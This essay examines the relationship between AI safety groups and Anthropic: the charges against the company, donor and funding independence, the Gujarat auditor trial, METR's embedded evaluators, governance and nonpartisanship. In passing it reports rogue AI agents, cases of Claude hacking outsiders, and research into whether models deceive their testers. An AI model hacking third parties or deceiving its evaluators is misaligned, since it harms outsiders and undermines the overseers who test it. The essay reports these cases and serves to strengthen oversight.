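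Anthropic's founders tried to avoid the same problem. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in Anthropic, appoints four of the company's seven directors. But the founders effectively choose the other three, and they can dissolve the trust if all seven founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders back them. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their power. This would closely resemble events at OpenAI, where employees who stood to gain from the company's success sided with the chief executive against the board.

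### The case for backing the most careful developer

Anthropic's supporters assume that somebody will build the most powerful AI. They argue that if everyone who fears the technology refuses to work on it, only people who don't fear it will work on it. A campaign to shame AI companies, they say, would also do the most harm to the ones that respond to criticism, and so might give the lead to a company that ignores the risks.

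They also argue that a careful leader can set an example. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and defended it at length in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei listed things that Anthropic had done for safety to its own disadvantage. It had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, blocked many biology questions that might help someone make a weapon, delayed Mythos and refused to sell to Chinese companies. He wrote that rivals are much more likely to follow a company at the frontier.

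There is some evidence that rivals copy a developer's safety commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. But rivals can also copy a retreat, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause even if others did not.

A leading developer may also be more persuasive when it asks for stricter rules. People may suspect a failing company of wanting to hobble its rivals, but a successful one is asking to limit something that makes it rich. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was isolated, but also that more people at rival labs had come to share its worry that AI was advancing too fast for anyone to control. It's hard to know how much credit Anthropic deserves, since rogue AI agents were also giving people reason to worry that summer.

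Lastly, some safety research requires frontier models. Someone studying whether a very capable model deceives its testers needs access to one, and a developer that cares about the answer is likely to give more access.

### What the support costs

In 2022 a well-known blogger compared AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental campaigners went to the same parties. He still saw good reasons for safety advocates and AI labs to stay on friendly terms. The labs paid for safety teams and shared their models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, and they might turn against people who tried to stop their research.

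A company's needs can come to define what "safety" means. Anthropic needs methods that make its next model behave well enough to sell. If the community's best researchers spend their careers on such methods, it may gradually stop asking whether anyone should build the next model. Critics therefore say that the emphasis on technical fixes benefits the labs. Others reply that this assumes the fixes won't work, which is the point in dispute. The reply is fair, but a group can still check which requests it no longer makes of developers and whether it ever decided to drop them.

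Critics may also hold back, and those who hope to work for the leading developer soon are the most likely to do so. Many still speak out. In November 2026 the heads of the Center for AI Safety and MIRI, along with ControlAI's leadership, signed a public attack on Anthropic, according to Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a commentary hostile to both sides. But these groups mostly want to slow or stop frontier development, so they probably never expected much help from the company.

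The last drawback is faster AI development. Amodei championed GPT-3 while at OpenAI, and its success persuaded other companies to build much larger models. Anthropic's reputation for safety has since helped it recruit people who might not have worked for an ordinary AI company. Partly for this reason, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, calls Anthropic "arguably the worst" of the developers in *Anthropic delenda est*. She thinks its talk of safety is lip service. One reply is that slowing AI by a few months isn't worth it if the only people left building it are those who don't worry about it. The choice depends on how long the delay would be and how much difference worried employees make inside a company, and there is little evidence on either.

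### The charges against Anthropic

The criticism has become much more specific since 2025. The table lists the main charges and the replies from Anthropic's staff and supporters. It draws partly on Mowshowitz and NPR.

| Charge | What critics point to | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic broke its word about the frontier | Early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, understood that it would release only models that rivals had already matched. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and said it pushed the boundaries of AI | Some employees say this was an early strategy and never a commitment |
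| It drops promises quietly | Its 2023 policy promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. Later versions left this out, and the change log didn't mention it | Amodei says the 2026 rewrite was needed for flexibility, which doesn't explain the silence about earlier changes |
| It silenced former staff | Some severance agreements banned criticism of the company, and also banned people from revealing the ban | In July 2024 it said it was removing these terms and wouldn't enforce the old ones |
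| It lobbies against rules it says it wants | It pushed to weaken California's SB 1047, got most of the changes it asked for and still didn't formally support the bill | An employee says it was trying to turn a strong bill that couldn't pass into a weaker one that could |
| Its governance is weak | The founders and shareholders together can dissolve the trust | The trust appoints a majority of the board |
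| It played down its own incidents | It told Congress that cases of Claude hacking outsiders were best seen as the result of a misconfiguration | It later withdrew the claim, and Amodei accepts that the company handled this badly |

Anyone can check some of these charges by comparing two versions of a policy. Others, such as claims about what Anthropic's lobbyists told European officials in private, come from people the critics won't name. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the factual claims were wrong and that he would have quit long ago if he believed them. But he said he had no time for a detailed answer and that much of what he knew wasn't public.

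The charge about SB 1047 is hard to settle because the governor vetoed the bill even after Anthropic had won changes that weakened it, and he might have vetoed the original too. The dispute over New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, is clearer. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, who wrote the law, answered that it covered only developers that spent over $100 million on computing power to train a model. Clark's other complaint, that some definitions were unclear, is more reasonable.

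One reader of the 2025 charges against Anthropic objected to the word "untrustworthy" because the critics hadn't said what standard they were applying. OpenAI also had secret agreements that banned criticism, and the critics think Anthropic's rivals are worse. Another reader pointed out that a company is made up of thousands of people, and that nobody has to decide whether to trust it as a whole. He was more concerned that Anthropic's leaders fear misaligned AI much less than he does, which would be a problem even if they were honest.

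Safety communities can usefully ask what the company will do when a particular promise becomes hard to keep. Its record is mixed, since it dropped the promise to pause but kept its limits on military use.

Calvin's criticisms in October 2026 were mostly about speed. He listed deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill. Amodei called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. The draft was a variant of the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no law. He thinks Anthropic can be the best available developer and still not be good enough.

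The MisAnthropic Statement, published the day before the stock market listing, was more critical. It said that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds ever better successors, "yet races to build it first", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. This supports the charge well, because Anthropic was presenting the same process it had warned about as a selling point.

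The list of signatories is less useful as evidence, because they can't all want the same thing to happen to Anthropic. They include two Nobel laureates, in economics and physics, and both people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down. One signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, a rival company.

Critics also doubt that the trust would stop a dangerous release. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) relays two criticisms from The Verge. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that the trust's members have no authority over day-to-day decisions, and a former employee said the trust had no "meaningful power". But ordinary boards don't run companies day to day either. A better test would be whether the directors the trust appointed have ever delayed a model that the founders wanted to release, and Anthropic could publish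 the answer.

### Tallinn's defence of investing

Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic and is one of the largest donors to AI safety work. People often ask him why he invests in something that frightens him, and he accepts that the criticism is fair. He describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he gives three reasons for it.

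Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so he thinks Anthropic would probably have taken venture capital and started on time if he had refused. Being richer also lets him give more away. His investments do best if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs the money. If progress stalls, he loses money, but safety work needs less of it.

The first reason is probably right about the money, but Anthropic may have gained more than money from Tallinn. He admits that investors who cared about safety might have helped it recruit its first staff, although he isn't sure. He also worried at the time that investing would look like approval. Wei Dai, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest for this reason, and because he believed owning shares might bias what he thought and said about the company.

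The other two reasons don't require anyone to back a start-up. A donor can now buy shares in Anthropic or a chipmaker on the stock market. The money goes to whoever sells the shares, so it helps the company very little, but the donor still profits if AI succeeds commercially. The donor could still be biased, because their wealth depends on the company's success.

Tallinn's investment in Anthropic doesn't seem to have silenced the people around him, which is somewhat reassuring. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, marked Anthropic down for retreating from its pledge, and its president, Max Tegmark, signed the MisAnthropic Statement. A smaller organisation with a single donor might find it harder to criticise a company that donor had invested in.

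When asked, Tallinn said he didn't think the world would obviously have been better if he had refused to invest in Anthropic. Someone who thinks Anthropic made the race much faster will find this modest claim inadequate.

### Persuade them to stop, or keep one ahead

By late 2026 the argument was mostly about what to ask of the developers. One side wants to persuade them to stop, while the other wants to keep the most responsible company in front because the leader will have the most say when the dangerous decisions come. Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place" after six companies signed Trump's safety accord in September.

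*A frontier AI company should shut down* makes the boldest case for stopping. At least three AI companies have suggested that they might prefer to go slower, but that their competitors would carry on recklessly. If one of them shut down, governments would find it hard to ignore, and the rest would have some evidence that coordination was possible. The essay concedes that a closure probably wouldn't produce good laws or a general slowdown, but argues that it is a better bet than racing while doing some safety research.

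In a milder version, the company stops training more capable models but keeps selling its existing ones. It would keep some income and could use its staff for safety research. But customers would gradually leave for better models, and shareholders who had just bought in at a $1.5 trillion valuation would be furious. Nobody has found a close precedent. The nearest may be the clothing company Patagonia, whose owners gave nearly all of it to a climate charity in 2022, but Patagonia continued to make clothes.

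A third possibility is to negotiate a slowdown. One advocate guessed that if Anthropic had really tried, it would have had about a 10% chance of getting OpenAI and Google to slow down with it, and suggested that it hire professional negotiators. Someone else put the chance much lower. Even a small chance might be worth the cost of a few negotiators, and Anthropic could try without falling behind.

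People's answers depend largely on how likely they think disaster is. Someone who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 5% may be grateful that Anthropic, which has some of the best models, is also one of the more careful companies. To someone who puts it at 80%, being more careful than OpenAI hardly matters, and Anthropic has mainly helped to raise the level of capability that other companies are racing to beat. Someone told an OpenAI employee who had defended Anthropic's existence that these differing estimates were probably the real disagreement between him and Anthropic's critics.

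A group that isn't sure which figure is right can decide whether to support a developer one action at a time, rather than committing to loyalty or hostility. For example, it could have praised Anthropic's work on SB 53 and opposed its draft federal bill. A sensible advocate would treat a senator the same way. The group should avoid general endorsements, such as telling young researchers that working at Anthropic in any role is good for the world, because they also cover whatever the company does next.

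### Whether anyone leads for long enough to court

Keeping a responsible company ahead also requires a lead that can last. According to data published in 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the leader in capability changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median leader kept its place for about seven weeks.

Seven weeks is less time than most groups need to hire someone or decide on a grant. A safety group that courted whichever developer was in front would constantly be building new relationships and explaining away what it had said about the previous leaders. But the lead moves among a handful of companies, so a group close to one that has just been overtaken is still close to a company that will probably lead again. Good relations with several developers, on the same terms, would be more useful than a special relationship with one.

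The figure is stronger evidence against the idea that a responsible leader could use its advantage to slow down. Under version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic may delay a dangerous model if it has a clear lead. If a typical leader loses its place within two months while working as fast as it can, a company that stopped for six months of safety tests would usually fall behind, and the clause might very rarely apply.

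The data don't measure how far ahead each leader was, and a company may have a much better unreleased model. They also describe a period when people did most of the work of building AI, but Mint reports that Claude accounted for over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. If AI that builds AI gives the leader a growing advantage, as Anthropic told investors it might, the next company to take the lead could keep it for years. Its goodwill would then be far more valuable, its mistakes more dangerous, and its promises harder for outsiders to enforce.

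The leading developer can change. OpenAI was the safety community's great hope in 2017, but Anthropic overtook it in market value in May 2026, according to Axios. Nobody can be sure which company will look most responsible in 2030, so a safety group should be careful about defending any of them in terms it would later have to retract.

### Three checks a group can run on itself

#### Would we publish this criticism if a rival had done the same?

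A group can test whether it favours a developer by imagining the same story about a competitor. Suppose OpenAI had told Congress that its agents' break-ins were best understood as a configuration problem, then withdrawn the claim. A research group that works closely with Anthropic could write down what it would have said about OpenAI, then compare that with what it said about Anthropic. A better test is to have a colleague remove the names from a story before anyone drafts a response, although people who follow the field closely will often guess them.

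A safety group can check itself for bias by comparing how it has responded to similar conduct by different developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both had secret agreements that stopped former staff from criticising them, and both dropped them in 2024 after the agreements became public. A group that published three articles about OpenAI's agreements and none about Anthropic's should be able to explain why. There may be a good reason, such as a difference in how many people the agreements covered. The group should also check for the opposite bias, because a group that wants to look independent may attack Anthropic for things it would forgive in Google.

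#### Who among us holds shares?

The answer should cover spouses, trustees and major donors as well as staff. It should also include interests other than shares, such as a job application or a donation expected once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares. This would show who would lose what if the group published something that hurt the company.

A commenter who criticised the 2025 charges against Anthropic mentioned that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. Because he disclosed this, readers could take it into account. The shares don't make his argument wrong, and since OpenAI is a rival, it isn't clear which way they would bias him. Inside a group, a researcher with a large stake in Anthropic can still explain how the company works, but shouldn't decide whether to publish a report on it.

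#### What would make us withdraw support?

People easily excuse each small step when they haven't said which step would be too far. Before he joined Anthropic, the employee who defended the company against the 2025 charges wrote down what would make him quit, and he added to the list later. He would leave, for example, if Anthropic abolished the trust without a good replacement, or if it seriously or wilfully broke its scaling policy or misled the public about it. He also decided in advance not to count his pay or his planned donations as reasons to stay.

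This is a good practice, but the wording matters. After the 2026 rewrite, another commenter asked him why the change didn't count as a violation. Anthropic had followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so it arguably hadn't broken any rules. A clearer condition would be "if Anthropic removes a safeguard that we have publicly relied on, whether or not it follows its own rules".

While relations are good, a group should write down and date a list of company actions that would lead it to withdraw support, and name someone with no stake in the company to judge whether any of them has happened. It should also decide what withdrawing support would involve, since "reconsidering the relationship" can mean nothing. It could stop recommending jobs at the company, return the company's money, or leave a joint political campaign. If the group finds that it can't do any of these, it already depends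 on the company too much to judge it fairly.

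## How to stay independent in money, access, staff and publication

A group's checks on itself work only if someone applies them when doing so is hard, for example when a donor is waiting or a company has just offered access to its new model. Rules and contracts settled beforehand depend less on anyone's courage. Outsiders can pressure an organisation through its money, its access to what it studies, its staff and its freedom to publish. METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, is a useful case because it takes no payment from AI companies but needs their permission for much of its work.

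### Money

A donor who provides most of a group's budget can influence its work without threatening anyone. The director knows how many colleagues she would have to dismiss if he left, and she may think of them when she reads a draft that criticises a company he has invested in. A group can limit this pressure by capping any one donor's share of its budget, keeping reserves and disclosing its donors.

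Suppose an advocacy group spends $2 million a year, and one donor gives $1.2 million of it, or 60%. If that donor leaves, the group falls short by $100,000 a month. With six months' spending in reserve ($1 million), it can carry on unchanged for ten months. In general, a group can last r/s months, where r is its reserve in months of spending and s is the share of its budget that the donor provided.

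| Reserve | Donor gives 60% | Donor gives 30% | Donor gives 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months' spending | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 6 months' spending | 10 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| 12 months' spending | 20 months | 40 months | 60 months |

Halving a donor's share of the group's income helps the group survive losing that donor as much as doubling its reserves would. If the group also cuts spending, halving the share helps much more. With six months' reserves and an immediate spending cut of a quarter, the group lasts 17 months after losing a donor who gave 60% of its income, but ten years after losing one who gave 30%.

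A cap can be expensive, though. If nobody else gives more, a group with a 30% cap could accept only about $343,000 from this donor, and its budget would shrink to $1.14 million. It would do better to cap how much of its spending depends on him. It could take the full $1.2 million, run a $1.14 million programme and save the other $857,000. After a year it would have nine months' spending saved, enough to keep the programme running for two and a half years if he left. But the programme would be 43% smaller than if the group spent everything, and the donor would have to accept most of his money sitting in a bank. People who think little time is left will find that hard to justify.

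Reserves can keep a nonprofit running when its income falls. Redwood Research, which tests AI companies' safety methods, took in $10 million in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article about the field's finances. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, drawing on its assets to keep paying its researchers, and the $6.5 million it had left would have covered more than two further years at that rate. The article treats the drop in income as a sign of fragility, but it may not mean that a donor withdrew, since charities often record all of a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it.

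Funding caps fail when donors who look separate depend on the same source of wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), directs 30% to 40% of tracked AI safety funding. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to the same article, about $32 million a year in AI safety grants disappeared when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. A group with a thousand small donors could have the same problem if they all work at Anthropic, so a cap should apply to each source of wealth rather than to each donor.

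Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers judge it but doesn't remove it. SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on safety, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no published conflict-of-interest policy for SaferAI. It notes that SaferAI has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which is some evidence that these ties haven't made it lenient.

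METR has plenty of money, with commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. Companies give it access to models and let it use them for free, but it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says METR deliberately moved away from the field's main funder. In September, however, the blogger Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares indirectly help to pay for METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without having checked it. Moskovitz answered that his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit. That addresses the suspicion that he profits, but the foundation still has more to give away when the share price rises. METR could best answer the charge by listing its donors' stakes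 in AI companies next to the amounts they give.

### The Gujarat trial

The best causal evidence on who should pay an inspector comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Even so, plants could often buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably weren't taking them.

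Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the state regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of these for a treatment with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
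- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to do the work properly. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

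Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke. When the colleges took their own measurements, 59% of the readings exceeded that limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The treatment cut such false reports by about 80%. Average pollution from the treated plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes hardest, cleaned up.

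Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them. Much of the lying therefore came from plants hiring their own auditors rather than from a few dishonest auditors. Some lying continued under the new system, where suspiciously many readings still fell just under the limit.

The four parts were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. Rechecks do little if plants can still hire auditors known to be lenient, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

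### What carries over to AI

Illinois's audit law, as the lawyer Charlie Bullock describes it, lets AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, and so does the White House accord. Gujarat had the same arrangement before the trial, and its certificates and rotation rules didn't make it work. A state could instead copy the reform tested there by charging developers a levy, drawing auditors by lot from an approved list, and paying a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests.

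This would be harder than in Gujarat. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organisations can test a frontier model. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding. A lottery among three evaluators would achieve little if two of them already worked with the company.

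The colleges could also put the same instrument in the same chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. Two honest teams could reach different answers, so paying auditors for agreement might only teach them to copy each other. Rechecks would work better for plain facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it described or made the fixes it reported.

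Lastly, accurate audits made the plants cleaner because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or power to about one in ten of the plants. If an AI auditor reports only to the company's board, as under the accord, the board may ignore even accurate findings.

### Access

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that no law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to give METR access. METR could therefore lose the chance to do its work, though it doesn't fear losing a paying client as Gujarat's auditors did.

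The remedy is to put the right of access into a contract or a law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. He committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI promised something similar. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that by October 15 Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on misalignment.

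Anthropic compares them to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had rejected that comparison a month earlier, arguing that METR has too few people and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. A bank inspector works for the government, and the bank can't remove him. Six people will also struggle to keep track of a company with thousands of employees, but they will see much more than an outside team that tests a finished model for a few weeks.

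| | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Can the company drop the inspector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Yes |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers, by lot | A central pool | No |
| Illinois audit law | The company | The company | Yes, by hiring another |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic, if METR agrees | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies equipment and an office | Yes, according to Gyges |

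Illinois requires the audit but leaves the company in charge of the auditor. Under Anthropic's arrangement, METR doesn't depend on the company's money, but Anthropic started the arrangement voluntarily and can end it. A law that required embedded evaluators and let a public body appoint them would fix both weaknesses.

Until there is one, a contract can provide some protection. It should run for a fixed term that covers several model releases, list the grounds for ending it early, and require the company to publish its reason if it does so. The evaluator should keep the right to publish what it has already learned. The listed grounds would have to include a security breach. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. After a worse breach, Anthropic might reasonably suspend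 access, or might use the breach as an excuse to get rid of a critic, and an arbitrator could decide which it had done.

A contract also helps only if the evaluator is willing to enforce it. If METR sued Anthropic for access, other developers might hesitate to give it access themselves. METR is somewhat protected because it has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its website already marks whether each report involved the company. If METR also listed what each developer had let it see, anyone could notice when a company stopped cooperating.

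### Staff

Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside, since accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

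Cooling-off periods can limit this. For example, an evaluation group could keep new staff from OpenAI off work about the company for two years, and require anyone who begins job talks with a company to leave any project about it the same day. Restricting where departing staff can work is harder. METR is based in California, where the law voids most agreements that stop someone from taking a particular job. It could still publish where its former staff go, so readers can see whether evaluators often join the companies they assessed.

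Cooling-off periods shrink an already small pool of qualified people. If METR barred everyone who had recently worked at a developer, it would lose some of the people who best understand how developers work. A narrower rule would let them explain a company's systems but not write or approve the conclusions.

Now that Anthropic is listed, evaluators need a separate rule on shares. They could ban staff from owning individual shares in any company they assess but allow broad index funds, through which half the country may soon own a little of Anthropic. Someone who leaves Anthropic for an evaluator this winter couldn't comply, because she can't yet sell most of her stock. She would have to disclose the shares and stay away from work on Anthropic.

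Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision, works badly when the person stepping aside is in charge, because the staff who decide in her place know what she would prefer and will still work for her afterwards. Someone outside her chain of command, such as a board member with no ties to the company, should make the decision and sign it.

The six people METR has at Anthropic will come to like the people they work with, which is a more ordinary problem. METR could bring them back after a year, but Gujarat's auditors also rotated and still lied, because the next plant wanted a lenient auditor too. It would help more if colleagues who had never worked in Anthropic's office reviewed each report before METR published it.

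### Publication

A company can control what the public reads even if it doesn't interfere with an evaluator's money, access or staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluator at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

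Only METR is in the top tier. It can also publish without approval, and Anthropic may ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may then tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

When a company can refuse permission to publish, readers see only the reviews it allowed. They can't tell whether SecureBio has found nothing alarming or has found something it isn't allowed to publish. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they know the results. Evaluators could likewise announce each review when it starts, so that people could ask about any that weren't published.

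METR has shown that it will publish unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about the risk from models that automate AI research. When Anthropic planned changes to its report, METR wrote an updated review, kept the original online and explained how the two reviews differed. Five months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access, so the criticism apparently didn't end the relationship. But outsiders can't tell whether METR held back other criticism.

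METR's November 5 report was a harder test. Its researchers had spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing Anthropic's staff. They estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

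Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said publicly that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its scaling policy's threshold of two years' progress in one. Anthropic can't have found this convenient two weeks before its listing, when Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

However, Anthropic redacted much of the report, including what METR described as some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz says the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted. Someone who expects progress to stall can therefore read that METR disagrees but can't examine its argument, and has to rely more on METR's judgement than on its evidence.

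Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The second is a good reason for secrecy, but the same redaction can protect both the public and the company's profits, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

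McCandlish said this investigation was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, so the short list of permitted redactions may not have applied to it. An explanation of why research is speeding up is neither customer data nor legal advice, and only some of it would concern model architecture. If Anthropic removes similar passages from the embedded team's first report, that will show the list is broader than it looks.

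One remedy is to let a second body read the full text and state whether the redacted passages support the conclusion. METR has done something like this for Anthropic's reports. For its May review, METR read five passages omitted from the public version and tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced the review, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Another evaluator, or the government's testing centre, could do the same for METR's reports.

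### What a company's structure can protect

Companies can also use their legal structure to protect themselves, mainly from their own investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a public purpose in its charter. If they delay a lucrative model because it seems dangerous, they can cite that duty to shareholders who accuse them of wasting money.

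But it doesn't require them to delay anything. The law leaves the balance to the directors, and in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over it, not people whom a model might harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that it "cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is costly.

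The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make the directors care about that purpose. Its five trustees vote together through one share that they can't sell and that pays them nothing, so a buyer can't tempt them with a high price. But the trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust elects three of its four directors outright. Nobody can appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

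This structure protects Anthropic fairly well from its new public shareholders. An investment fund that wants faster releases can buy shares, but it can't outvote the founders, who hold 51% of the shareholders' votes. The structure does much less to protect the company's purpose from the founders. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that the trust would gain control only after that.

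A share sale puts particular strain on such arrangements. Before the listing, Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions, citing rules that restrict what companies may say while selling shares. A company that has promised to be open about danger may go quiet just when investors and reporters are paying most attention. After the listing, employees may apply the kind of pressure that OpenAI's board faced in 2023. If the trust's directors wanted to delay a dangerous model in spring, when Anthropic's staff became free to sell their shares, thousands of people would have a financial reason to object.

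Anthropic could prepare for this by promising now to publish any decision to overrule the trust. The trustees could also use the powers they have. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not. They may have thought a request unnecessary because METR reviewed two sections anyway, but if so, they could explain that.

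The listing does add one safeguard, because a listed company has to report regularly to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. A false statement about safety is therefore riskier in a prospectus than in a blog post, though the threat of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to make every promise vaguer.

### Nonpartisanship

Political parties put pressure on advocates, as donors do, and many groups respond by formally committing to be nonpartisan. The rule usually bars endorsing candidates, which American charities must avoid anyway to keep donations tax-deductible. Stricter groups also don't comment on issues outside their purpose.

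A good argument supports the stricter rule. If an advocate tells a Republican senator that AI might kill everyone, then posts every day about immigration, the senator may decide that she is on the other side and wonder how urgent she thinks AI is. When Democrats take over Congress in January, some groups will be tempted to take up the party's other causes, but an AI bill will still need Republican votes.

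Silence on other issues may not keep AI safety from becoming partisan. Climate campaigners also appealed to everyone's interest in survival, but climate change still became a partisan issue in America. Campaigners made this easier by joining left-wing causes. But their remedies also threatened industries with the money to portray the whole subject as left-wing, and AI companies have the money to do the same.

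A nonpartisan group also loses potential allies. Many people on the left distrust concentrated corporate power, and some critics think fewer members of the safety community would have joined AI companies if the community had been closer to them. A group that never endorses anyone can't reward a politician who took a risk for its bill. Staff have to keep some of their beliefs to themselves, sometimes on matters they care about a great deal.

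The rule does the most damage when a group takes it to mean criticising both parties equally. If one party blocks every safety bill, a group that blames "Congress" misleads its own members. The group would do better to publish its criteria before the session starts, judge every member of Congress by them, and accept that one party may score much worse.

On balance, the strict rule makes sense for a group that needs votes from both parties, and even more for an evaluator, whose findings should be equally credible to both. It makes less sense for a mass movement that wants to halt AI development, because it needs large numbers of angry people, most of whom will have other political commitments.

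### A dated register of positions

An organisation can write down its promises and positions, with the date of each, what would justify changing it and who has to hear about the change first. It should do this while nobody is pressing it to change them. The entries below are invented examples.

| Date | Promise or position | What would justify a change | Who must be told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
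| December 2026 | Evaluator's principle: we publish every finding, or state that we have withheld one | A court order, or a detail that would help someone cause mass deaths | Readers, in the same report |
| December 2026 | Advocacy group's principle: no more than 30% of our spending depends on one source of wealth | The loss of another large donor, for at most a year | Members and other donors, within a month |
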